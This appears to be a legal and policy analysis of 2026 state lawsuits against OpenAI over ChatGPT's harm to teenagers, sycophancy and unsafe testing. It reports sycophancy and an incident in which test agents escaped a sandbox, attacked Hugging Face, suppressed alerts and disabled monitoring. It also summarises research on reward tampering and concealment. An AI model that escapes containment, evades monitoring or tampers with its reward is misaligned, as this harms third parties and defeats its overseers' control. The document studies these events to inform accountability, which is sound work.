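Florida sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims. Four rest on the state's deceptive-practices statute, including one that OpenAI collects data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Five are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, and fraud, and the last is for public nuisance.

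Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to families as safe while knowing it was not. The state also alleges that ChatGPT helped Adam Raine plan his suicide and advised the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University. Much of this comes from private lawsuits and press reports, and OpenAI will be able to contest it. Florida opened a separate criminal investigation after prosecutors read the accused man's chats, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

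Some of the allegations concern how OpenAI developed its models. Florida says OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to get ahead of Google, and gave it one week of safety testing when it needed months. Altman allegedly overruled staff who asked for more time. OpenAI's team that assesses catastrophic risks later conceded that the process had been "squeezed". Florida also says that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control very capable AI, then gave it 1% or 2%.

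If true, these claims matter beyond chatbots, because a company that rushes its tests can miss any kind of danger. They explain the harm to users less well. Florida says that the sycophancy began in 2025. If so, a longer test in the spring of 2024 could not have found it. Tests for catastrophic risks might also have missed how a model treats a suicidal teenager over months of conversation.

The state wants damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. It says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, though it is very unclear whether a court would count that way.

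Florida asks the court to forbid all the practices it complains of, including offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing". Such an order could constrain development, but a judge would first have to decide what counts as adequate. Florida proposes no standard for this, and it does not ask for outside testing or a delay to any model.

On 12 June a group of states followed with a subpoena. Like the FTC's civil investigative demands, a subpoena requires a company to hand over evidence but not to change a product.

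### Eight more states, then Texas

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. Their main claim is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. They also accuse it of using children's data without proper consent, and of using flattery and imitation emotion to make people dependent on ChatGPT. (They make claims about rogue AI agents as well, which raise different legal questions.)

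The states rely on different statutes. Nebraska, for example, is suing under two consumer-protection laws and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

Texas went further when it sued nine days later. It wants OpenAI to bar minors from ChatGPT and to get approval for new models from a court-appointed expert, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026). The approval requirement would constrain development, since the expert could hold up a release. Its effect on catastrophic risk would depend on what the expert had to examine. An expert appointed to look for advice on suicide and eating disorders might approve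 a model that was very good at designing pathogens.

OpenAI replied to the eight states that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Those figures don't address the states' main complaint, because the worst alleged harms involve very heavy users, and a low average is compatible with a small number of teenagers spending hours a day with the chatbot.

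OpenAI also said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". This is a reasonable objection to regulating by lawsuit, because a court order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, and a teenager could quickly switch to another chatbot.

Altman told Politico that the world should accept some bad things in return for the benefits of AI. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, responded, "We refuse to accept that," according to Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*.

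### Who can take credit for the teen protections?

OpenAI introduced most of its protections for teenagers before any state had sued it.

| When | Lawsuits and official action | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| April to early August 2025 | The suicide case against Character.AI was under way | Withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o; trained GPT-5 to flatter less |
| Late August and September 2025 | 44 attorneys general wrote a letter about AI (25 August); Adam Raine's parents sued (26 August); the FTC questioned seven companies | Introduced parental controls; announced age prediction |
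| October 2025 | The Raine case and the FTC's study continued | Retrained ChatGPT's main model to respond better to people in distress |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | 42 attorneys general sent their letter and set a deadline | Began to introduce age prediction |
| June to August 2026 | Florida sued; a group of states sent a subpoena; Meta settled with nearly every state | Launched ChatGPT for Teens |
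| October 2026 | Nine more states and several private plaintiffs sued | Promised further improvements |

OpenAI released the parental controls within about five weeks of the Raine suit. The 44 attorneys general had sent their letter only one day before the suit, so we can't tell from the dates alone which of the two prompted the controls. The suit probably had more influence, because it named OpenAI, described one boy's conversations in painful detail and demanded money. OpenAI may also have started work on the controls before either, since five weeks is not long to build them.

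These changes are all consumer-facing, and the controls are limited. According to Florida, teenagers don't have to link their accounts to a parent's. Even when the accounts are linked, parents receive alerts only in "limited situations" and can't see what their child has told the chatbot.

Age prediction estimates from a person's use of ChatGPT whether they are under 18. OpenAI announced it in September 2025 and began to introduce it the following January, the month of the attorneys general's deadline. The letter may have hurried the launch, but it can't have given OpenAI the idea. (Florida's later complaint that the free version had no age verification may still be correct, since an estimate verifies nothing.)

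The change that the states most likely brought about is ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, two months after Florida's suit and the subpoena. It has stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. In the same month, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, which showed OpenAI how expensive such cases could become. But private suits were accumulating too. By mid-October OpenAI faced about 80 suits over harm to people, according to an unofficial count in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), and the great majority were private.

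Public and private cases both deserve credit for the changes. Florida and Iowa both cite suits that bereaved parents had already filed. The families found the evidence, and the states added penalties and the power to ask for statewide orders. Pressure from the families alone would probably have led OpenAI to improve its teen protections, but perhaps later.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August, so the states' October suits cannot have caused the launch. The launch may even weaken the suits. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all the states' allegations may date from before ChatGPT for Teens existed. A judge has less reason to order a safeguard that OpenAI has already adopted, although the states could still win penalties for past conduct.

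Earlier in October, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for its suitability for children, found that some of the protections in the teen version of ChatGPT did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product, Fortune reports. The finding weakens OpenAI's use of the teen version as an answer to the states, although that version may still be safer than what came before, because imperfect protections can prevent some harm.

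### How training on approval produces flattery

A company can add parental controls and age checks without changing the model, but sycophancy comes from training. To fix it, the company has to change how it trains its models.

Developers usually begin with a model that predicts text, then train it on people's judgments, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several answers to the same question and a person picks the best. A second model learns from thousands of these choices to predict which answers people will like. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher on the second model's predictions.

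This process doesn't check whether an answer is true or good for the person who asked. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the scoring model learns that preference and the training amplifies it. If people chose the flattering answer 55 times out of 100, a model that only maximised its score would flatter them every time, because flattery would score higher. Developers limit this by penalising a model that strays too far from its starting point, but training still pushes it towards flattery.

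In the spring of 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users complained that the model had started praising almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which the attorneys general cite in their letter, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its release process did not include a test for sycophancy at the time.

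In a December letter, the attorneys general accepted that developers do not intend this behaviour. Florida's attorney general signed the letter, but six months later his complaint called sycophancy a feature OpenAI had designed to manipulate users into longer conversations. OpenAI does gain when people talk to ChatGPT for longer, and it chose to train on users' ratings. Still, the public evidence fits carelessness better than a plan, because OpenAI would hardly have withdrawn the flattery so quickly if it had wanted it. Florida's claims for negligence and defective design could succeed without proof of a plan.

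### Measuring sycophancy

Florida's statistics are poor measures of sycophancy. The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but the right answer to many questions is yes. It also cites the case of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT allegedly persuaded over several weeks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found in the logs that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. These figures are good evidence of what happened to Brooks but weak evidence about the typical user, since his case came to light because it went so wrong.

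A better test is to ask a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once after the user gives an opinion. If the model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly when asked neutrally, but only 70 when the user first states a wrong opinion, those opinions have reduced its correct answers by 20. Testers can also ask a model to review the same essay for someone who claims to love it and for someone who claims to hate it. Conversations about grief or mental illness are harder to score because they often have no right answer, so developers need experts, or another model following written criteria, to judge the replies.

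In the system card for GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, OpenAI said that it had scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a training signal. On OpenAI's own test, the main GPT-5 model's sycophancy score was about a third of GPT-4o's.

### Did legal pressure change the training?

The timing makes it hard to credit the states with OpenAI's changes. The company withdrew the GPT-4o update nearly four months before the Raine suit and released GPT-5 almost three weeks before it. User complaints and public embarrassment explain both changes better than the law does, though OpenAI already knew from the case against Character.AI that a chatbot company could be sued over a suicide.

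The stronger evidence of legal influence dates from October 2025, when OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it had updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It also added emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard safety tests for future models. This changed both training and testing, so it mildly constrained development. OpenAI presented the changes as the result of work with mental health experts, but they came two months after the Raine suit and addressed much the same problem, so the suit probably contributed.

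Legal pressure probably affected how OpenAI trained its models, and most of that pressure came from one family. The states' later actions have had no comparable publicly known effect. OpenAI's known responses since December 2025 have been age prediction and a teen product, which mostly determine who gets which version of ChatGPT.

### Would it help with more dangerous behaviour?

A model that flatters people has learned to win approval without deserving it, and that lesson could generalise. A coding model might learn to write programs that look correct to the person rating them, and a much more capable model might learn to hide a failed safety test. If the same flaw in training causes all of these behaviours, developers who learn to detect and correct flattery are practising on a relatively harmless case.

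Researchers at Anthropic tested part of this idea in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward by cheating, first by agreeing with a user's political views and later by worse means, such as altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. It rewrote the code in only 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model without the training never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials. The trained model had practised other kinds of cheating by then, so flattery alone did not produce the result. Training the model to stop flattering users made it tamper with its reward less often but did not eliminate the tampering.

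That last finding is a reason for caution. A developer could bring its sycophancy score down and leave a worse habit partly intact.

Flattery is also unusually easy to catch, because it appears in the answer and anyone can check for it by repeating the question with a different opinion attached. An AI agent that sabotages a safety test may leave nothing suspicious in its answers, and it may behave well whenever it recognises a test. Using a sycophancy score as a training reward is also risky, because the model is again learning to please a judge. If the judge looks for gushing praise, the model can learn to flatter more subtly.

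The link to misuse is even weaker, because someone who wants help with a pathogen needs accurate instructions, and a model that has learned to contradict its users may give better ones.

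## Can consumer-protection law reach the testing of unreleased models?

The suits over flattery and suicide concern a publicly available chatbot. Developers also run models that the public can't use, either because launch is months away or because they built the models only for research. Consumer law is hard to apply to these models because no consumer has bought or used them.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents inside a sandbox, a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. Hundreds of these agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and data, to find answers to the test. According to California's figures, reported in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 700 agents took roughly 17,600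 hostile actions over two and a half days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and broke into OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July.

A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was the main cause of the Hugging Face breach. Many rules on AI begin to apply when a company puts a product on the market, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's rules may not cover this model. The breach also matters for catastrophic risk. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, calls it the kind of "warning shot" that safety advocates had long worried about,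 and OpenAI used the same phrase.

### The states' first demands

The attorneys general of 15 states, all Republicans, wrote to Sam Altman on 3 August. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they asked OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of record, including everything on earlier break-ins by its models and on staff requests for better safeguards. They told the company not to punish whistleblowers. They also asked it to "cease and desist" from all internal tests that push models towards advanced hacking until it showed that it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way".

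That last request would have been an unusually direct constraint on development. No privacy regulator or consumer agency had previously told OpenAI to stop a kind of safety test. The letter also put the burden of proof on the company, as regulators do for new medicines but consumer law normally does not.

But the letter had no legal force, and OpenAI had begun stopping the test runs on 19 July, two weeks before it arrived. OpenAI doesn't seem to have treated the tests as forbidden afterwards. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published on 26 August, reported new results from the same hacking benchmark and said that some research work was slowly resuming under tighter controls. There is no public sign that OpenAI satisfied the attorneys general first. The letter may have made OpenAI more careful about how it resumed, but the embarrassment of the attack would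 have done that anyway.

Alabama followed with a subpoena, announced on 24 August. The Alabama Attorney General's Office announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), names the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act as the main law in question. Attorney General Steve Marshall called the attack an "AI lab leak". His chief counsel, Katherine Robertson, said in mid-September that Alabama had not received everything it had sought and wanted to know what had gone wrong before deciding on further action, according to Knowles (2026), in *Katherine Robertson*. She also said that attorneys general have more agile tools than Congress. Alabama did issue its subpoena quickly, within five weeks of OpenAI's admission, but getting a full response was taking longer.

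The eight states that sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users added claims about these agents, which one complaint called "cyberhacking agents". Fortune reports that the states accused OpenAI of creating models that hacked other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. Idaho listed the harms to the public as lost loved ones, cyberattacks and "now a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

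In 2023 the campaigners who asked the FTC to act against GPT-4 conceded that existential risk was outside the agency's authority. Three years later Idaho cited something close to existential risk in a consumer-protection complaint. The phrase probably carries little legal weight, since Idaho can win without showing that civilisation is at risk. Its case depends on a more ordinary claim that the other states also make: that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT went through adequate safety testing while the company was undermining safety for profit. OpenAI answered that it was reviewing its models' behaviour and had found nothing close to the July attack.

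The October claims cite the agents as further evidence that a consumer product is unsafe. A court could decide the cases entirely on ChatGPT's responses to teenagers.

### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, sued OpenAI over the testing itself on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of "knowingly developing advanced AI models" without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The state attributes the attack to OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous, with their usual protections removed, in an environment with known weaknesses.

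The state also alleges that the July attack was one of many. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint does not make clear how serious most of these incidents were, and OpenAI maintains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the Hugging Face incident was the worst it had found. Still, the number is useful to outsiders. An investigation produced it and the lawsuit made it public, whereas OpenAI's answers to the FTC in 2023 were never released.

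Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and says he should have received much more than he did. He alleges that the company replied with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, presents this alleged obstruction as central to the suit. OpenAI says it has been transparent. Both descriptions may be partly right, because the company has published a very detailed account of one attack, including extracts from the agents' reasoning, but much less about the other incidents.

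The suit is based on two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and misleading advertising. The Civil Code lets a public officer act to end a public nuisance. Neither law mentions AI or requires a company to have released a product.

### Were OpenAI's assurances misleading?

A state can treat a false statement in a developer's published safety framework like any other false claim by a business, for example if the developer says that it monitors its models continuously but doesn't. The state doesn't need a new AI law to do this. The court only has to compare what the developer does with the standard it set for itself, so it doesn't have to decide how much monitoring a frontier model needs.

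According to Headwaters Wire, California alleges that OpenAI failed to put in place the continuous, robust monitoring called for in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The state also cites repeated public assurances that OpenAI tested models in secure sandboxes and under constant oversight.

Much of the evidence for this comes from OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams saw agents getting onto the internet without permission. Axios reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed testing. The company has since written that some of these signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

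OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI later estimated that the version it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. This would make it hard to argue that the monitoring was continuous.

OpenAI could argue instead that it never promised to monitor this kind of work. It was already monitoring many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, so a general statement about monitoring was true of much of what it did. The exact wording will therefore matter a great deal. Courts usually don't hold companies liable for advertising slogans, and "We are committed to robust monitoring" is closer to a slogan than to a checkable claim such as "We monitor all tests of our most capable models."

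Accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. In August it added that an internal alert on 19 July started the investigation, which connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The 15 attorneys general wrote that OpenAI identified its own models as the source only after Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI, and California alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. These accounts are partly compatible, since a company can notice something odd on its own network and still need outside information to understand it. But if OpenAI's version turns out to be false, California will be able to cite a misleading statement about the attack as well as the misleading statements made before it.

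California would have a harder time showing who was deceived. Almost nobody chooses a chatbot after reading how its maker isolates research models, so OpenAI could argue that its statements about that isolation are not material under the FTC's definition.

California's own law requires less of the state. The attorney general has to show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, without having to produce anyone who was. He can also point to business customers, who have more reason than a teenager to care whether a supplier can control its own software. A bank that lets OpenAI's agents into its systems may well have read the company's safety documents first. The same statute also forbids "unfair" practices, so if the deception claim fails, the state can still argue that reckless testing was unfair regardless of what OpenAI had said about it.

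Deception law can hold a developer only to what it has promised. Tarn, the invented developer, could publish a framework with no commitment on monitoring and then monitor nothing without deceiving anyone. Statutes such as California's SB 53 reduce this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but Tarn could still write one that commits it to little. The legal threat works best on a company that has already made specific promises and would lose customers or staff by withdrawing them, which is roughly OpenAI's position.

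### Is dangerous testing a public nuisance?

The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI said. Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance includes anything injurious to health or that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. It is a public nuisance if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable, and they judge whether it is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the activity's usefulness.

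The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls the use of nuisance law against a chatbot unusual. EPIC describes Florida's nuisance claim as being about the marketing, sale and distribution of ChatGPT. States and cities brought similar suits against opioid makers, with mixed results. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company no longer controlled its pills after selling them.

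California's claim avoids that objection because OpenAI's models were running on computers the company managed when they attacked. This is closer to the traditional core of nuisance law, which covers dangerous activities on someone's premises. A standard example in American legal textbooks is storing explosives in the middle of a city, where neighbours can ask a court to have the explosives moved before they go off. If a judge accepts the comparison, nuisance law could be applied to a loss of control before it causes a disaster, which is difficult to do under the FTC's unfairness test.

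California's courts have also interpreted the doctrine fairly broadly. In 2017 an appeal court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous. They eventually settled for $305 million.

The comparison with explosives has weaknesses. Gunpowder threatens the people who live near it, so a court can mark out the area at risk. In its complaint, California describes the public at risk as anyone who relies on a computer system or an internet connection, which is effectively everyone. OpenAI will probably argue that this turns nuisance into a general law against risky technology, and that the July attack harmed only one company and a few account holders elsewhere. The state can answer that the other incidents also affected public bodies. It cites attacks on informational websites and on foreign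 government databases that hold sensitive health information.

An order to abate a nuisance is meant to end a problem that still exists, so OpenAI could also argue that the nuisance ended when it shut down the research model and rebuilt its defences. But according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If that was still happening in October, more than two months after the attack, the problem was not over.

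The most interesting part of the case may be how to weigh harm against usefulness. Developers run hacking tests to learn what a model could do in the wrong hands, and a model that refuses to hack will score badly whatever its real ability. So OpenAI had a good reason to remove the safeguards that make its public models refuse. It had no comparable reason to leave the monitoring off, because monitoring a model doesn't change its score. California only needs to persuade a judge that OpenAI could have run the tests more safely at an acceptable cost, even if the tests were useful. OpenAI's own findings about its monitors are good evidence of that.

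### What California wants, and what it could cost

California is asking for an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance, the surrender of profits and civil penalties.

The injunction would matter most for safety. A judge might order isolated test systems, constant monitoring and outside inspection, which would fully qualify as a constraint on development. Judges are not experts on sandboxes, but this one could start from the rules OpenAI has adopted since the attack. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol (one of the two models involved in the attack) can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI can drop these rules at any time. A court order could make them binding and let the state check compliance,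 without requiring anything that OpenAI has called impossible.

The research model was never on sale, so it earned nothing directly. To win its claim for profits, California would have to show that careless testing made OpenAI's commercial products more profitable, perhaps by getting them to market sooner. An award of profits would take OpenAI's money but leave its models alone, unlike the algorithmic disgorgement that the FTC has used.

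The two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, each face penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each hostile action in that attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
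| Each time a Californian read a misleading safety page (invented number) | 50,000 | $250 million |

For the 80 incidents, the total is 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. For the 17,600 actions, it is 17,600 × $2,500 × 2 = $88 million, slightly more than the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

A court would decide what counts as a violation, and it would probably not count each of the 17,600 hostile actions. The law punishes business practices, and OpenAI made only a handful of decisions about how to run its tests. For the deception claim, the natural unit is a misleading statement or a person it reached. California's courts have accepted very large totals on that basis. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, counting individual marketing communications. OpenAI may therefore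 face larger penalties for its published statements than for the hacking, even though the hacking did the visible damage.

### The 2025 agreement on OpenAI's restructuring

California already had some authority over OpenAI before the attack, because OpenAI began as a charity and state attorneys general supervise charities. By 2025 the company wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have sued to stop it, but in October 2025 both agreed not to, on conditions.

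Under the agreement, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company, OpenAI Group PBC. On safety and security decisions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety in the development and deployment of models, and it can stop a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

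Bonta mainly accuses OpenAI of putting growth and speed ahead of safety, and OpenAI had promised him nine months before the attack that it would not. That promise helps California because it makes it harder for the company to say that nobody had asked it to rank safety against growth and speed. It also gives California a reason to sue the foundation as well as the business, since the foundation is supposed to be in charge of safety.

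The agreement may offer a simpler route than consumer law, because the state would not have to identify a consumer who was misled. If OpenAI broke a condition, the state could try to enforce the agreement or use its powers over charities. California has not based this suit on the agreement or those powers, perhaps because the conditions are too general to enforce easily. A duty to consider only the mission governs how directors reason, so a director who honestly thought that fast testing served the mission would have complied with it.

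OpenAI can also use the agreement in its defence. California looked closely at how the company governs safety and accepted it, and OpenAI says that the committee oversaw its review of the attack. But the agreement is weak in this case because the committee's strongest power is to halt a release, and there was no plan to release the research model. The committee's general oversight also covers development, but the 80 incidents suggest that this was not enough.

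### Was any consumer harmed?

OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. If so, its paying customers lost nothing. The attack harmed Hugging Face, users whose login details the agents found and used, and the other services the agents entered on the way.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in July that he would not sue OpenAI, and asked it for $100 million worth of computing power and the full records of what the models had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). OpenAI can use this to argue that the two companies have settled the matter between themselves.

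A lack of consumer harm is a weaker legal defence than it sounds. California's attorney general can obtain penalties and an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law without proving that anyone lost money. The nuisance claim protects the public at large, including people who have never used ChatGPT, and Hugging Face's willingness to forgive doesn't bind them. The lack of consumer harm would be a much bigger obstacle under the FTC's test for unfairness. It could also lead to lower penalties in California, because the seriousness of the misconduct is one of the factors the court must consider.

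Private plaintiffs face a stricter test under the same statute, because since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property themselves. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert its own resources to counter the practice. Four advocacy organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, therefore have a chance of getting past this stage with a suit they prepared against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is dated 12 November, four days before California's suit. It relies heavily on the developers' own warnings, such as the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

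### Could federal law override the states?

Congress does not appear to have passed a law on how developers must contain models during internal tests, so California's laws have little federal law to conflict with. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute. The FTC's proposed policy on truthful answers would not help OpenAI either, since an order requiring it to keep agents inside a sandbox would not change what a model tells its users.

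California also benefits from suing under old laws that apply to every business. When the federal government challenges an AI statute, it can at least argue that the state has singled out an industry. It would be stranger to argue that AI companies alone are exempt from the ordinary rules on false claims and nuisances. A challenge would also be politically awkward, because the 15 attorneys general who first told OpenAI to stop its tests belong to the president's party, and his FTC is investigating the same kind of incident.

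A new federal law would be the more serious threat. If Congress set national rules for frontier developers and barred states from regulating the same subject, OpenAI could argue that the ban covers court orders about testing, even those based on general laws. Whether the ban did cover them would depend on its wording.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has found. His claim about other labs is fairly well supported. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their models had hacked real systems during testing. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

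"Others did the same" is a poor legal defence for OpenAI, but it is a better argument about policy, since an injunction would bind OpenAI alone. Still, its competitors have some reason to fear being next, because the private suit already names four of them and Bonta could reuse most of his theory. A developer that reads the complaint carefully will probably check whether it does the monitoring it has advertised.

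Pusateri also listed what OpenAI had done since July, including stronger safeguards, technical and independent reports, and a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the models' behaviour separately and published their findings. OpenAI had also paused some of its training. All of this came before California sued, so the suit cannot have caused it, and most of it came before Bonta served his subpoena. The letter of 3 August might have contributed to the later measures, but OpenAI had announced tighter controls and plans for stronger protections on 21 July, when the only pressure came from the attack and the publicity.

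Bonta rejected the idea that OpenAI could "pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI has not really tried to do so. It has described its models as taking dangerous actions "that no human directed", but it has also said that the incident should never have happened and that its own training may have encouraged the behaviour. During one training run, agents were sometimes rewarded for cheating by getting around the limits of their environment. California could use this to argue that the attack was foreseeable, although OpenAI seems to have understood the pattern only when it later reviewed its records.

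No court appears to have ruled on these questions yet. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after being served to respond, so as of early December OpenAI may not have filed its answer. It will probably first ask the judge to dismiss the nuisance claim, the newer of the two theories. A case like this can take years to reach trial, and unless California wins a temporary order before then, OpenAI can keep testing new models under its own rules.

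## Has enforcement slowed the training or release of frontier models?

Since 2023, European privacy regulators have delayed several chatbots, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. The European delays came partly from enforcement, but people elsewhere were already using the affected models. There is little evidence that enforcement caused the 2026 training pauses.

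### Late launches in Europe

Google opened Bard, its first rival to ChatGPT, to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023. On 10 May it extended the chatbot to 180 countries and territories, none of them in the EU. In mid-June Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that Google had planned to launch Bard in the EU that week but had not given the commission a detailed briefing or a data protection impact assessment. Google postponed the launch until 13 July, when it gave users clearer information and more control over their data.

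Europeans therefore waited 16 weeks longer than Americans, but the DPC's objection probably caused only the last four weeks of that delay. Google had left the EU out before the DPC objected. It may already have feared privacy regulators, since Italy had acted against ChatGPT nine days after Bard opened. But in May Bard worked only in English, Japanese and Korean, which gave Google another reason to wait.

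Meta's assistant, Meta AI, took much longer to reach the EU. Meta launched it in the United States in September 2023. In June 2024, when Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts, it said it would not launch the assistant in Europe for the time being because without such data it could offer only a "second-rate experience". Nine months later it launched a text-only version in the EU with a model it had not trained on EU users' posts, so the missing data had evidently not made a launch impossible. The DPC's objection probably contributed to the delay, but Meta also had an interest in showing Europeans what they would lose under strict regulation.

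| Product | First public launch | EU launch | Wait | Part that privacy regulators probably explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 16 weeks | About 4 weeks, perhaps more |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | Nearly 18 months | Some of the last 9 months |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Withheld under the licence | No launch date | Some; Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation |
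| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | Unclear; no documented privacy reason |

In all four cases the developer had finished training the model and released it elsewhere. The same was true of ChatGPT during its four weeks offline in Italy. The restriction on Llama is the weakest, because Meta published the weights for download and relied on a licence to keep Europeans from using them, which will deter a company with lawyers but not someone planning a cyberattack.

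Regulators could in principle intervene earlier under European privacy law, because developers must complete the impact assessment before they process personal data. In September 2024 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether Google had met this duty for PaLM 2, one of the models used in Bard. Google had announced PaLM 2 sixteen months before and had since replaced it with Gemini, so even a finding against Google could not have delayed the model's training.

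### A chronology of the 2026 pauses

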